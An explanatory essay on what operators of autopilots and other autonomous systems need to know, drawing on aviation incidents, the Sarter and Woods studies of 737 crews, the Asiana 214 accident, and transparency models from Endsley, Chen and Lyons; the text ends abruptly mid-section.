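# What operators need to know about the status and behaviour of autonomous systems, and how to communicate it

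## What it means to supervise an autonomous system

In supervisory control, a person gives an automatic system a goal, watches it pursue that goal and steps in when it fails. Airline pilots work this way for most of a flight. So do the staff of chemical plants and power stations, drivers whose cars steer themselves on motorways and, more recently, people who hand programming or office work to AI software. The *operator* is the person responsible for watching and stepping in. An *autonomous system* chooses and carries out actions over a period without step-by-step human commands. Much of the research comes from aviation, because airliners had capable autopilots early and investigators publish what went wrong.

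### From controlling to supervising

Cruise control shows the change on a small scale. Without it, a driver who wants to hold 100 km/h looks at the speedometer, compares the reading with her target, and presses or eases the accelerator. Engineers call this a control loop, which consists of a desired state, a means of moving towards it, and feedback that shows the remaining gap. Because the driver is part of the loop, she also learns about the condition of the car. If the engine is losing power, she notices that she has to press the accelerator further than usual.

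With cruise control on, the system compares the car's speed with the speed the driver has chosen and adjusts it. The driver still brakes when necessary. She uses the pedals less, but she now needs to know whether the system is controlling the speed or only standing by, what speed it has stored, and what the "resume" button would do. Adaptive cruise control, which also keeps a distance from the car ahead, gives her more to keep track of. For example, the car may slow behind a lorry, and the driver may forget that she set 120 km/h an hour ago. When she turns onto an exit ramp and the lorry is no longer ahead, the car accelerates.

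Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher at the University of Miami, saw the same shift on the flight deck. He reported in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that automated cockpits demanded less physical work but a great deal of planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives. The equipment was highly reliable and worked as advertised, but it also made new and more serious human errors possible, and many pilots worried about becoming complacent.

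### Modes, mental models and surprises

Many of those errors involve *modes*. A mode is a state in which a system follows a particular set of rules and goals, so the same input can have different effects in different modes. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives a household example in which someone presses the power button on a universal remote to start the DVD player but turns off the television because the remote was in TV mode. *Mode awareness* is the operator's knowledge of which mode the system is in and how the system will behave and change in that mode.

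A remote control changes mode only when somebody presses a button, but an advanced autopilot also changes mode by itself, for instance when it reaches a target altitude or to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe condition. Sarter and Woods point out in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that the more modes designers provide for flexibility, the more the supervisor has to know about the system and keep track of.

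Operators predict what a system will do using a *mental model*, their understanding of how it works. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 show that this model can fail even when the machine follows its rules exactly. An electric motor trims the aircraft's nose up or down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, and several automatic systems can command the motor. Pulling back on the control column stopped the motor if the autopilot was trimming the nose down, but not if a system called MCAS was doing so, because the designers had disabled the cut-out switch whenever MCAS was active. Barshi, Degani and colleagues observe in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that a pilot might not know which system was moving the stabiliser, and so could not predict whether pulling back would help. The behaviour was completely predictable to the designers, but the crew in the first crash did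 not know that MCAS existed.

An *automation surprise* occurs when the system does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) uses simulator studies, pilots' reports and incident data to describe how these events unfold. First, the crew's expectations begin to differ from what the automation will actually do. The crew generally notices this from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, for example when the aircraft flies through a target altitude without levelling off. By then there may be too little time to recover.

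They found that the risk is greatest when the system acts without having just been instructed to, the operator's mental model has gaps, and feedback about present and future behaviour is weak. All three conditions hold for the driver on the exit ramp if her dashboard shows the stored speed only as a small number.

Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported on three years of research with Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The crews were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on their workload and errors. Researchers still repeat four questions taken from his work: what is it doing, why is it doing that, how did I get into this mode, and what will it do next? Barshi and colleagues credit all four to Wiener and note that pilots still ask questions of this type. The third was more likely added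 by Sarter and Woods, who used it in the title of their paper. Woods and Sarter present their longer list as an extension of Wiener's. It includes the question of how to make the machine stop, which matters at least as much in an emergency.

Operators need different information to answer each question. For "what is it doing", they need the name of the current mode and its target. For "why", they need the rule or condition that triggered the behaviour. For "how did I get here", they need a history of recent changes, and for "what next", they need the plan. If a display shows only the active mode, operators must remember or infer most of this.

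Human factors researchers call an operator's grasp of a situation *situation awareness*, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and predicting what comes next. The driver behind the lorry perceives that her speed has dropped to 80. She understands why if she realises that the system is keeping its distance, and she predicts what comes next if she expects the car to speed up once the lorry is gone. *Transparency* is the extent to which the interface shows the system's actions, plans, reasons, predictions and limits. A widely used model of transparency has three levels copied from Endsley's. Even a very transparent display does not give situation awareness to an operator who is looking elsewhere.

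An operator is *out of the loop* when they no longer follow the task closely enough to take over well. According to Endsley, flight management systems made navigation much more accurate but also introduced potentially catastrophic errors, including mode errors, misprogramming and out-of-the-loop errors.

### Norman: the trouble is feedback

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), published in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in 1990, that inappropriate feedback caused such failures, rather than the "overautomation" that critics commonly blamed by the late 1980s. Automation that handles normal conditions well but gives people no continuous feedback on what it is doing leaves them unprepared when it reaches its limits.

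His clearest example comes from an incident report that an airline captain filed in 1987. The three-engine aircraft had just levelled off at 35,000 feet. The second officer was feeding all the engines from tank 2 when he noticed that the level in tank 3 was falling, which made no sense. The captain sent him into the cabin to look at the wing. Meanwhile, the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right and told the first officer to switch off the autopilot. The aircraft immediately tended to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, leaving the aircraft about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been turning the wheel to correct for the growing imbalance without alerting the crew.

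The wheel moved in front of the crew, so they technically had the information, but a slow change in a control that nobody is holding is a poor signal. Norman took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a NASA simulator, and the second officer again missed the wheel position, even though he had read the incident report beforehand.

Norman then imagines that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. To the captain, the flying is automatic either way. But the first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would have started looking for a cause. To show that the problem does not require automation, Norman cites the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft on Cape Cod with a human at the controls. The captain had become incapacitated, perhaps by a heart attack. His failure to respond to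 the first officer's callouts raised no alarm because he ignored callouts on ordinary days too. The case supports the claim about feedback, but it also shows that human colleagues do not always provide the running commentary that Norman wants from machines.

Norman argued that designers leave the commentary out because the automation does not need it, and the engineer's task is finished once the device performs its function. He proposed making automation either less intelligent or more intelligent. The more intelligent kind would keep people informed continually and unobtrusively, much as crew members chat about what they notice. He did not mean more alarms, and he gave the buzzer that sounds at a single fixed threshold as an example of how not to inform people. He acknowledged that, although any competent programmer could write a monitor for excessive wheel correction, the next fault would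 involve some other system, and nobody knew how to build a machine that could recognise, in general, what was worth mentioning.

Another of Norman's cases supports his argument only in part. In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power on its outer right engine over the Pacific and fell from 41,000 feet to 9,500 before the captain regained control. According to the official US investigation, the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the crew knew about the engine. The flight engineer announced that it had flamed out, the crew requested a lower altitude and attempted a restart, and the captain disconnected the autopilot himself to get the nose down faster. Norman's account differs, saying that the autopilot compensated until it could do no more and the crew then had no time to find the cause. According to a summary of the investigation hosted by the University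 of Bielefeld, the captain had missed that the autopilot was already using all the left wheel deflection available to it. The NTSB attributed the accident to his preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The case therefore supports a narrower version of Norman's point, that the captain needed to know how much the autopilot was compensating and how little further it could go.

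### Bainbridge: the hardest tasks and the least practice

Even with that knowledge, the captain would have had to take over a large aircraft with unbalanced thrust at high altitude, at short notice. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had already examined this part of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants. She argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to remove him, but still leave him the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. These tend to be the difficult ones, and the design also takes away the routine work that would have kept him able to do them.

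She notes that an experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate. Manual skill and knowledge both fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over, at a moment when something is already wrong. A working operator also keeps in mind predictions and partly made decisions about the current state of the plant, which take time to develop. Manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do this, but someone who must act within a minute of an alarm doesn't have the time.

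Monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happened. Making operators write a log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the company installed the computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

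Bainbridge and Norman agree on a good deal. Like Norman, Bainbridge warns that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it, and she wants automatic systems to watch for unusual movements in the variables they control and to fail obviously. They differ on what the operator needs besides information. Norman mentions the decay of manual skills, but his remedy is a machine that communicates better. Bainbridge recommends a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, if management dismisses that idea, practice on a simulator. She wants automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. For faults that develop within seconds she wants a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and failure would be unacceptable, she says they should not build the plant. She also gives alarms a larger role than Norman does, including alarms on the alarms, though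 she concedes that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people.

Better displays may not be enough. Bainbridge speculates that, because people remember what they have had to think about, an operator who takes in a display without effort may learn little about how the process works. He will need that knowledge when something unfamiliar happens. This suggests that feedback and practice solve separate problems, since an operator can notice a fault in time and still lack the skill to deal with it. Norman came closer to her position in a later essay on self-driving cars, writing that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because the people supervising it become complacent.

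### What AI changes

The systems discussed so far follow rules that people wrote. An engineer can in principle list every mode of an autopilot and every condition that triggers a change, even if the list is too long for a pilot to remember. Developers train machine-learning systems on data instead, and nobody writes down the rules that connect input to output. MCAS was unpredictable to pilots but predictable to its designers, whereas a learned system may be unpredictable even to the people who designed it.

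Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose questions for finding out how an autonomous component can fail its operator. They ask whether the same input always produces the same response, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, whether performance falls off gradually near the edge of the conditions the designers planned for, and whether the system reports how confident it is. Generative models often respond differently to the same input because they randomise their output by design. The paper's example is an imaginary AI assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. Small changes in the data keep reordering the recommended sequence, and a busy controller cannot make sense of it in time. After a few such episodes, the controller may ignore the assistant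 or accept its sequences without understanding them. No measurements support the example, but both reactions are plausible, and a mode display would not prevent either of them.

Autonomous systems still have modes, but operators can predict less of a system's behaviour from its mode. A car with learned vision software still has its driver assistance on, off or standing by. A *software agent* (a program built on a language model that plans and acts through tools such as a code editor, browser or command line) may have one setting for reading files and another for changing them. An operator who knows that an agent is allowed to change files still doesn't know which files it will change, or how.

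The division of labour with these agents is the one Bainbridge described. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a commentator's blog post, applies her paper to office work in which AI agents do the job and a person monitors them in case something goes wrong. Much like her plant operator, a programmer who receives several hundred lines of finished code can judge whether the result looks acceptable but cannot follow each decision as the agent makes it.

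Agents can describe their work in ordinary language, an ability Norman found missing in autopilots. An agent can write that a test keeps failing and that it is trying another approach, much like the remark he imagined from the first officer. However, this account can be wrong. It is another output of the same model that did the work, whereas the control wheel's position in the fuel-leak incident, though easy to overlook, was a direct physical result of what the autopilot was doing. The operator therefore also needs access to the commands the agent ran and the files it changed.

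## Finding where operators lose track of the system

To inform operators better, designers first have to find out what operators misunderstand. They can start by asking them, but an operator with a false belief about a system has no reason to mention it until the system does something that contradicts it. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, therefore first collected pilots' accounts of surprises and watched crews learn a new aircraft, then built a simulated flight around the problems they had found.

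They studied the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, a computer that can fly the aircraft along a planned route. Pilots instruct it through two devices. They type the route, with its altitudes and speeds, into a keyboard unit with a small screen. They use the mode control panel, a set of knobs and buttons, to dial in a single heading, speed or altitude and choose a mode that will reach and hold it. The names of the active modes appear on a third instrument, the attitude display in front of each pilot.

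### Collecting surprises

Wiener had already asked Boeing 757 pilots whether they agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft did. A rating like this can show that there is a problem, but not where it is. Sarter and Woods put the same statement to 737-300 pilots at one airline, and also asked them to describe every surprise they could remember and every mode they did not understand. They sent the survey to 887 pilots, and 135 replied. Of those who replied, 67% agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that there were modes and features they didn't understand.

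Only 15% of the pilots surveyed responded, and those with an incident to report had more reason to answer, so the percentages are not very reliable. Their accounts are still useful, because a single well-described incident is enough to show that something can go wrong.

The largest group, 63 reports, concerned the modes that control climb and descent. In one case, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but nobody changed the cruise altitude stored in the computer. When the aircraft reached the descent point shown on the display, it flew on, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the crew worked out why. Once they started the descent themselves, the aircraft descended under computer control at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the calculated path. This set off an alert at air traffic control, and the speed rose to the aircraft's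 limit.

Another 54 reports were about typing. The airline was running three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats for entering an altitude restriction. A pilot who used the wrong format saw only the message "Invalid Entry", and some crews broke their altitude limits partly because of this. A researcher who studied the manual for one version would never have found the problem, which is a good reason to begin with people who use the system at work.

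Another 28 reports described mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Most often, the pilot had selected a fixed rate of climb or descent that was too high for the aircraft to keep its speed within the target range. The system then switched to a different mode to protect the speed, and the rate of climb or descent could change dramatically without further input from the pilot.

### Watching crews learn

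Survey answers depend on memory, and pilots can only report what they noticed. Sarter therefore sat in on 15 simulator sessions, each about three hours long, in which 10 crews were learning to fly the 737-300. The instructors often interrupted to ask questions, so she could compare what the pilots did with how they explained it.

Early on, crews entered data in the wrong format or could not find a page on the keyboard unit. By the last three sessions they had mastered these basics, but many had learned "recipes" for standard tasks and still could not explain how the parts of the system worked together. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers, does in a normal takeoff but fail to apply this to an aborted one. Psychologists call this *inert knowledge*, meaning that a person can state a fact but does not use it when it matters.

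Six of the ten crews had one pilot who had flown a computerised cockpit before and one who had not. Sarter also saw that the newcomers sometimes kept their questions to themselves because they felt they were slowing the session down, which neither a survey nor a test score would have revealed.

The difficulties that remained late in training were the same kinds that experienced pilots had described in the survey. This suggests that routine flying had not resolved them.

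### Provoking the problems in a simulator

Routine flying also rarely tests a pilot's understanding of unusual situations. Sarter and Woods suspected that surveys therefore understated the problem, so they designed a flight that forced every pilot to deal with such situations.

Twenty airline pilots each flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a part-task trainer, a fixed replica of the 737-300 cockpit that the airline used for teaching the flight management system. Fourteen had experience of computerised cockpits on airline flights, averaging 1,011 hours, and the other six were about to finish their training. An instructor acted as both the second pilot and air traffic control. An observer sat behind them, triggered failures and filled in a sheet that listed how each event might unfold.

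Each event tested a problem from the earlier stages. For example, to see whether pilots knew where the autothrottle got its target, the instructor moved the reference pointer on the engine display away from the value stored in the computer and asked them which one the autothrottle would follow. The researchers asked most of their questions during quiet periods, without pausing the flight.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. More than 14 showed deficiencies on each of seven other probes.

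| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 of 20 left out disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the mode indications during takeoff | 5 of 20 named both of the main ones |
| Say when the go-around mode, for abandoning a landing, becomes available | 5 of 20 knew the altitude |
| Leave the automatic approach mode once it is following the landing beams | 3 of 20 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |
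| Explain how two descent modes control speed | 9 of 20 knew it for one mode, 8 for the other |
| Say where each descent mode ends the descent | 12 of 20 knew it for one mode, 9 for the other |
| Explain the effects of losing the glideslope signal | 54% were right for a loss above 1,500 feet, 15% for one below |

The aborted takeoff shows how a small gap in knowledge can become dangerous. At the start of a takeoff, the pilot moves the thrust levers part of the way and presses a button, and the autothrottle pushes them on to takeoff thrust. The autothrottle keeps driving the levers towards that setting until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, so a pilot who pulls them back at 40 knots must also disconnect it, or the levers will advance again while the pilot is trying to stop. At 64 knots the autothrottle changes to a mode called throttle hold. From then on the levers stay where the pilot puts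 them, so pulling them back is enough at 70 knots.

Just before takeoff, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abort at 40 knots, rather than having them fly the abort. Sixteen described pulling the levers back, using reverse thrust and braking, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When asked directly whether they would also do that, three realised they had missed a step, and two were unsure and suggested holding the levers back by hand, just in case. Of the four pilots who had included the step from the start, one thought it was standard procedure and did not know what it prevented. Sarter and Woods concluded that 13 of the 20 did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff, while three understood it but failed to apply what they knew.

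When the autothrottle stops driving the levers, its label on the attitude display changes from N1, which refers to the engine speed the autothrottle is aiming for, to THR HOLD. Twelve pilots predicted only one of these two labels and three predicted neither. A pilot who isn't expecting THR HOLD is unlikely to notice that it has not appeared yet.

Sarter and Woods did simulate the failure for the glideslope probe. The glideslope is a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. When the signal failed at about 3,000 feet, the glideslope pointer and the guidance bars disappeared from the attitude display, and the aircraft kept descending at its current rate. A warning flag appeared only on a small standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to realise what had happened, although they were looking at the main display. At a typical descent rate of 700 feet a minute, an aircraft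 at 3,000 feet is a little over four minutes from the ground. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing symbols from a display is a poor way to indicate a fault. They did not time the pilots, so it is unclear how many were this slow. The percentages for the follow-up questions cannot come from all 20 pilots, but would fit a group of 13.

Experience gave only a limited advantage. The experienced pilots did much better than the trainees on three tasks, including planning a temporary descent to avoid other traffic, but none of these was among the seven in the table. They were also better at remembering to engage a mode after entering a new target. Five of the six trainees forgot this at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Pilots apparently learn what they practise every week, and they don't practise aborting a takeoff at 40 knots that often.

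### How far the experiment can be trusted

The 20 pilots were volunteers, so the results cannot show how common these gaps were among airline pilots. Even in a random sample, 16 out of 20 would give a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. Sarter and Woods also chose probes that they expected to cause trouble, so the results do not measure how often pilots lose track on ordinary flights. The results do show that a pilot can fly a computerised aircraft for a thousand hours and still misunderstand it in ways that matter in an emergency. Some of the pilots were unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, including one who said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

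The answers about the aborted takeoff need particularly careful interpretation, because describing an action is different from doing it. A pilot who forgot to mention the autothrottle might still feel the levers pushing against their hand and react correctly. Another might recite every step in a quiet cockpit but forget one when a fire warning is sounding.

Sarter and Woods criticise a test of situation awareness that stops the simulator to question the pilot, because the question itself reveals what is relevant. Their own follow-up question about the autothrottle gave three pilots this kind of hint. The glideslope failure is better evidence because nobody drew the pilots' attention to it beforehand.

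The experiment's evidence is weakest on causes. Sarter and Woods blame both poor feedback and incomplete mental models, but all the pilots used the same displays. Separating the two causes would have required a second group with better displays or better training.

### How the gaps arise

The three stages point to several recurring mechanisms. One is a mode change that nobody commanded, or that somebody commanded without knowing it. Sarter and Woods illustrate this with the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore. In their reconstruction, the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target and already levelling off. Under those conditions, the selection also activated open descent, a mode in which the engines go to idle and the aircraft holds its speed by descending. The crew discovered this 10 seconds before impact, too late for the engines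 to recover. Engineers can search for such traps by formally analysing the mode logic, but they cannot learn from that analysis what pilots believe about the logic.

Operators can also lose track of the system when it stores related targets in several places. When a 737-300 pilot reduced the cruise speed on one page of the keyboard unit, the descent speed stored on another page did not change. If the descent speed was higher, the aircraft accelerated when the descent began. The altitude set on the mode control panel could also override the typed plan. If the pilot forgot to dial in a lower altitude, the aircraft stayed at cruising height past the point where it should have descended.

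Weak signals allow these errors to persist. A mode change alters a few letters on one instrument, usually during a busy climb or descent, and the pilot has to know when to look there. If the pilot misses it and nothing bad happens, they carry the mistaken belief into the next flight. Weak signals also help to explain inert knowledge, because pilots who rarely see how a rule affects the aircraft get little practice applying it.

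### Asiana 214

Twenty years after Sarter and Woods' report, a crew's misunderstanding of their autothrottle contributed to a fatal accident. On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) describes how the crew lost track of what was controlling the aircraft's speed.

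Air traffic control had asked the crew to fly at 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway, and by then the aircraft was well above its normal descent path. To descend faster, the pilot flying, a captain in training on the 777, selected flight level change mode, which takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the mode control panel. The panel was set to 3,000 feet in case the crew had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already below that altitude, so it started to climb. An NTSB investigator quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said that the pilot had set the altitude himself less than a minute earlier and had apparently forgotten it.

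The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Moving the levers changed the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. He, the instructor beside him and a third pilot observing all missed the change. Roger Cox, who chaired the operations group in the investigation, explains that HOLD lets pilots adjust thrust temporarily by moving the levers, whereas pilots of older aircraft had to disengage the autothrottle first.

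The pilot believed that the autothrottle would resume controlling speed after he had overridden it. He also relied on a feature that normally engages the autothrottle automatically if the aircraft gets too slow, but this feature did not work in HOLD. His knowledge was wrong rather than inert, and the investigators found gaps in other Asiana pilots' understanding of the autothrottle too. The levers on the 777 stayed put when he expected them to move, almost the reverse of the aborted takeoff, where most pilots did not expect that the 737's levers would move.

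An informal habit among Asiana's pilots could have restored speed control by accident. For visual approaches, they switched off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then switched the monitoring pilot's back on. If both had been off at the same time, with the autopilot also off, the autothrottle would have returned to its speed mode and held the approach speed of 137 knots. On this flight, each was switched off, but never both at once. The NTSB investigators found no mention of the reset in Boeing's operating and training manuals for the 777, so pilots could not have learned from those manuals why the order of the switches mattered.

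At 500 feet the speed had just fallen to 137 knots, which would have looked correct at a glance. But the thrust levers were at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700, so the crew should have abandoned the landing. At about 200 feet they recognised that they were low and slow. The instructor called out "speed" at 90 feet, with the aircraft at 110 knots, and added thrust too late for it to climb away. The crew discovered the problem from the aircraft's behaviour, not from the mode display, as Woods and Sarter found with automation surprises generally.

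A clearer indication of HOLD would have given the crew an earlier chance to respond, but it might not have saved the flight. The crew also failed to watch the airspeed indicators, which would have shown the danger in any autothrottle mode. They were tired, the instructor was supervising a trainee for the first time, and Asiana did not encourage its pilots to fly manually. The aircraft had a low-speed alert, but its designers had intended it for cruising flight, when an aircraft has far more height to recover.

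Asiana and the investigators disagreed about how much the design was to blame. According to KQED, the airline accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed, but argued that they had reasonably trusted the autothrottle, and that Boeing should have designed it to maintain speed in HOLD. American and European regulators had previously warned Boeing about the problem. The NTSB put the crew's errors first, including the unintended deactivation of speed control. It also listed the system's complexity and its inadequate description in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training as contributing factors, and called for a simpler design as well as better training. That seems fair, since the pilot's mistaken belief was understandable.

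### How often pilots are surprised

Most misunderstandings end far less badly. In *Automation surprise* (2017), de Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each experienced about three surprises a year. In *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), de Boer and Dekker analysed further answers from the same survey. The median pilot made 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is roughly one per hundred flights. Fewer than 10% of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one led to damage. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and on duty periods longer than eight hours.

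Of the pilots who said how they discovered their most recent surprise, 89% had noticed it themselves, 7% had received an alert and 5% had heard about it from a colleague. De Boer and Dekker take this as evidence that pilots can correct their misunderstandings without help. But the survey asked only about surprises, so it missed every misunderstanding that pilots never discovered. If the Asiana crew had landed safely, they might never have learned that the autothrottle had been in HOLD. The figure of three a year is better read as a count of the misunderstandings that pilots discovered and remembered.

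The pilots' explanations are also hard to interpret. In 63% of cases they named a system malfunction as one of the causes. De Boer and Dekker argue that certified aircraft systems rarely fail, so most of these pilots had probably misunderstood a system that was working correctly. That is plausible, but the questionnaire could not confirm it for any individual event.

The paper also plays down excessive trust in automation as a cause, since it made up only 12% of the answers. However, pilots could tick several causes, and the 12% is a share of all 315 ticks. As a share of the 180 surprises, the basis used for the malfunction figure, it is 21%. Excessive trust may therefore have played a larger part than the paper suggests.

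Giving every pilot the same events to explain avoids some of this uncertainty. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five cases of unexpected automation behaviour. The share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19% to 86% across the cases. An average would have hidden the behaviour that about four in five pilots could not fully explain, which is the one a designer most needs to know about.

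## Listing what operators need to know

Designers can collect surprises only from a system that people already use. For a new system, they can start with the decisions the operator will have to make and work back to the information each decision requires.

The remote operator of an autonomous cargo ship, for example, supervises it from a control centre on shore. The ship has no crew, and it detects other vessels and steers around them by itself. The operator has to notice when the ship is about to do something dangerous and take over in time.

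### From goals to information

Endsley's *Determining SA Requirements* describes *goal-directed task analysis*, a method for listing what operators need to know. The analyst identifies the goals the operator must achieve, the decisions those goals involve, and the information the operator needs to make each decision well.

The analyst learns most of this by interviewing experienced operators. Manuals help the analyst prepare, but they leave things out. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the building floors she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, she expected no take-offs until after lunch. No official procedure would contain that rule, and a designer who moved her to a windowless room would have removed information she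 relied on. In one of Hoffman's interview guides, people describe their most recent case step by step, and the interviewer then asks what information they used for each judgement and where they got it.

The analyst uses the interviews to draw up a hierarchy of goals. Keeping a safe distance from other vessels is a goal, whereas checking the radar is only one way of pursuing it. Automation may remove the radar check, but the goal stays the same.

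The analyst then writes the decisions under each goal as questions, such as "Will the ship's planned turn avoid the other vessel?", and lists what the operator must perceive, understand and predict to answer them. Here, the operator must perceive the other vessel's position, course and speed, and the turn the ship is planning. She must understand which vessel has to give way under the collision regulations, and whether there is room for the turn. She must predict how close the two vessels will come, and how long she can wait before it is too late to take over. The ship's computers may not calculate that last item. Analysts find such gaps by asking what operators would ideally know, rather than what their present instruments show.

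Finally, other operators check the list. Sharma used the method with seven experienced merchant ship navigators, and *Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking* (Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin, 2021) applied it to docking. Experts like these know how to handle a ship, but most have never supervised a machine that does it. The analyst therefore has to add decisions that a conventional crew never faces, such as whether to accept the machine's plan. The questions pilots ask about their autopilots are a good source of ideas for these additions.

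The result is a long list with no priorities. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, after analysing what information people need to supervise an automatic collision avoidance system. Their analysis did not establish how much of that information to show or when. They expected that showing everything at once would overload the supervisor, while a few isolated items would not explain what the system was doing.

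### Three levels of transparency

A goal-directed analysis covers everything the operator needs, including the weather and the traffic. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, concentrated on what the operator needs to know about the system itself. Their model, developed at the US Army Research Laboratory, has three levels:

- Level 1 is the system's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. For example, the ship is steering itself and proposes to turn to starboard.
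- Level 2 is the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints the system took into account. The ship is turning because another vessel is approaching head-on, and shallow water limits how far it can turn.
- Level 3 is the predicted outcome, including the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the prediction. The ship should pass the other vessel at half a nautical mile, provided that vessel holds its course.

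These levels don't have to build on one another, unlike Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome, not the reasoning.

Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to increase trust in every case. An operator who learns that a system is unreliable in certain terrain should trust it less there. The aim is for operators to accept the system's proposals when it is right and override them when it is wrong. They also list a case in which the operator rightly overrides the system but makes the wrong correction. Information about the system cannot prevent that mistake on its own, because the operator must also know enough about the situation to find a better action.

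More information also means more reading. They suggest reducing the operator's work by having the system calculate the chances of success.

The levels are hard to keep apart in practice. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a display for a robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. The level 1 version showed the robot's location, goal, resources and what it had perceived around it. It also showed the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, which sounds more like level 2. A later version used halos around the icons for things the robot had perceived to show uncertainty. That uncertainty was about the present, although the model places uncertainty with predictions at level 3. Designers would do better to consider uncertainty at every level, because a confident prediction is of little use if the system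 has misjudged where the other vessel is now.

### Purpose, teamwork and the operator's own state

Joseph Lyons, another human factors researcher, had proposed a broader scheme in 2013. Bhaskara (2017) describes it alongside Chen's in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*. Lyons divides the information into six "models", four about the machine and two about the human and the team.

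| Lyons' model | What the operator should know | Nearest part of Chen's model |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Why designers built the system, and how it pursues that purpose | Partly level 1, which includes current goals |
| Task | Its current goal, progress, capabilities and tendency to make errors | Mostly level 1 |
| Analytical | How it reaches decisions | Level 2 |
| Environmental | How it senses its surroundings, and what it has understood about them | Levels 1 and 2 |
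| Teamwork | Who is responsible for which task, and how much autonomy the system has | None in the 2014 version |
| Human state | What the system has detected about the operator, such as fatigue | None in the 2014 version |

Designers know a system's purpose so well that they can easily forget to explain it to operators. Lyons gives the example of a robot that may override a human instruction. The operator should know beforehand that this can happen, and when and why. The crew in the first 737 MAX crash lacked this kind of knowledge about MCAS. A system's purpose rarely changes from minute to minute, so training is usually a better place to explain it than the main display.

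Lyons' analytical model lets the operator catch errors that the system can't detect. If she knows that a robot combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors, and hears that someone has tampered with the sensors, she can discount the robot's conclusions.

Lyons, however, has no separate heading for predicted outcomes, which is the strongest part of Chen's model. The 2018 paper brings Chen's model closer to Lyons's by adding teamwork and two-way communication. Its example is a planning system that reports which constraints it has considered. An operator who knows that one of them no longer matters can tell the system to ignore it, so the explanation is more useful because she can act on it. Bhaskara's review of five early studies found no clear answer to how much of this information operators should get, or which kind.

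### Seeing into the system and seeing through it

Transparency can mean seeing *into* a system's workings, such as its inputs, rules and calculations, or seeing *through* it to the task, without having to think much about the system itself.

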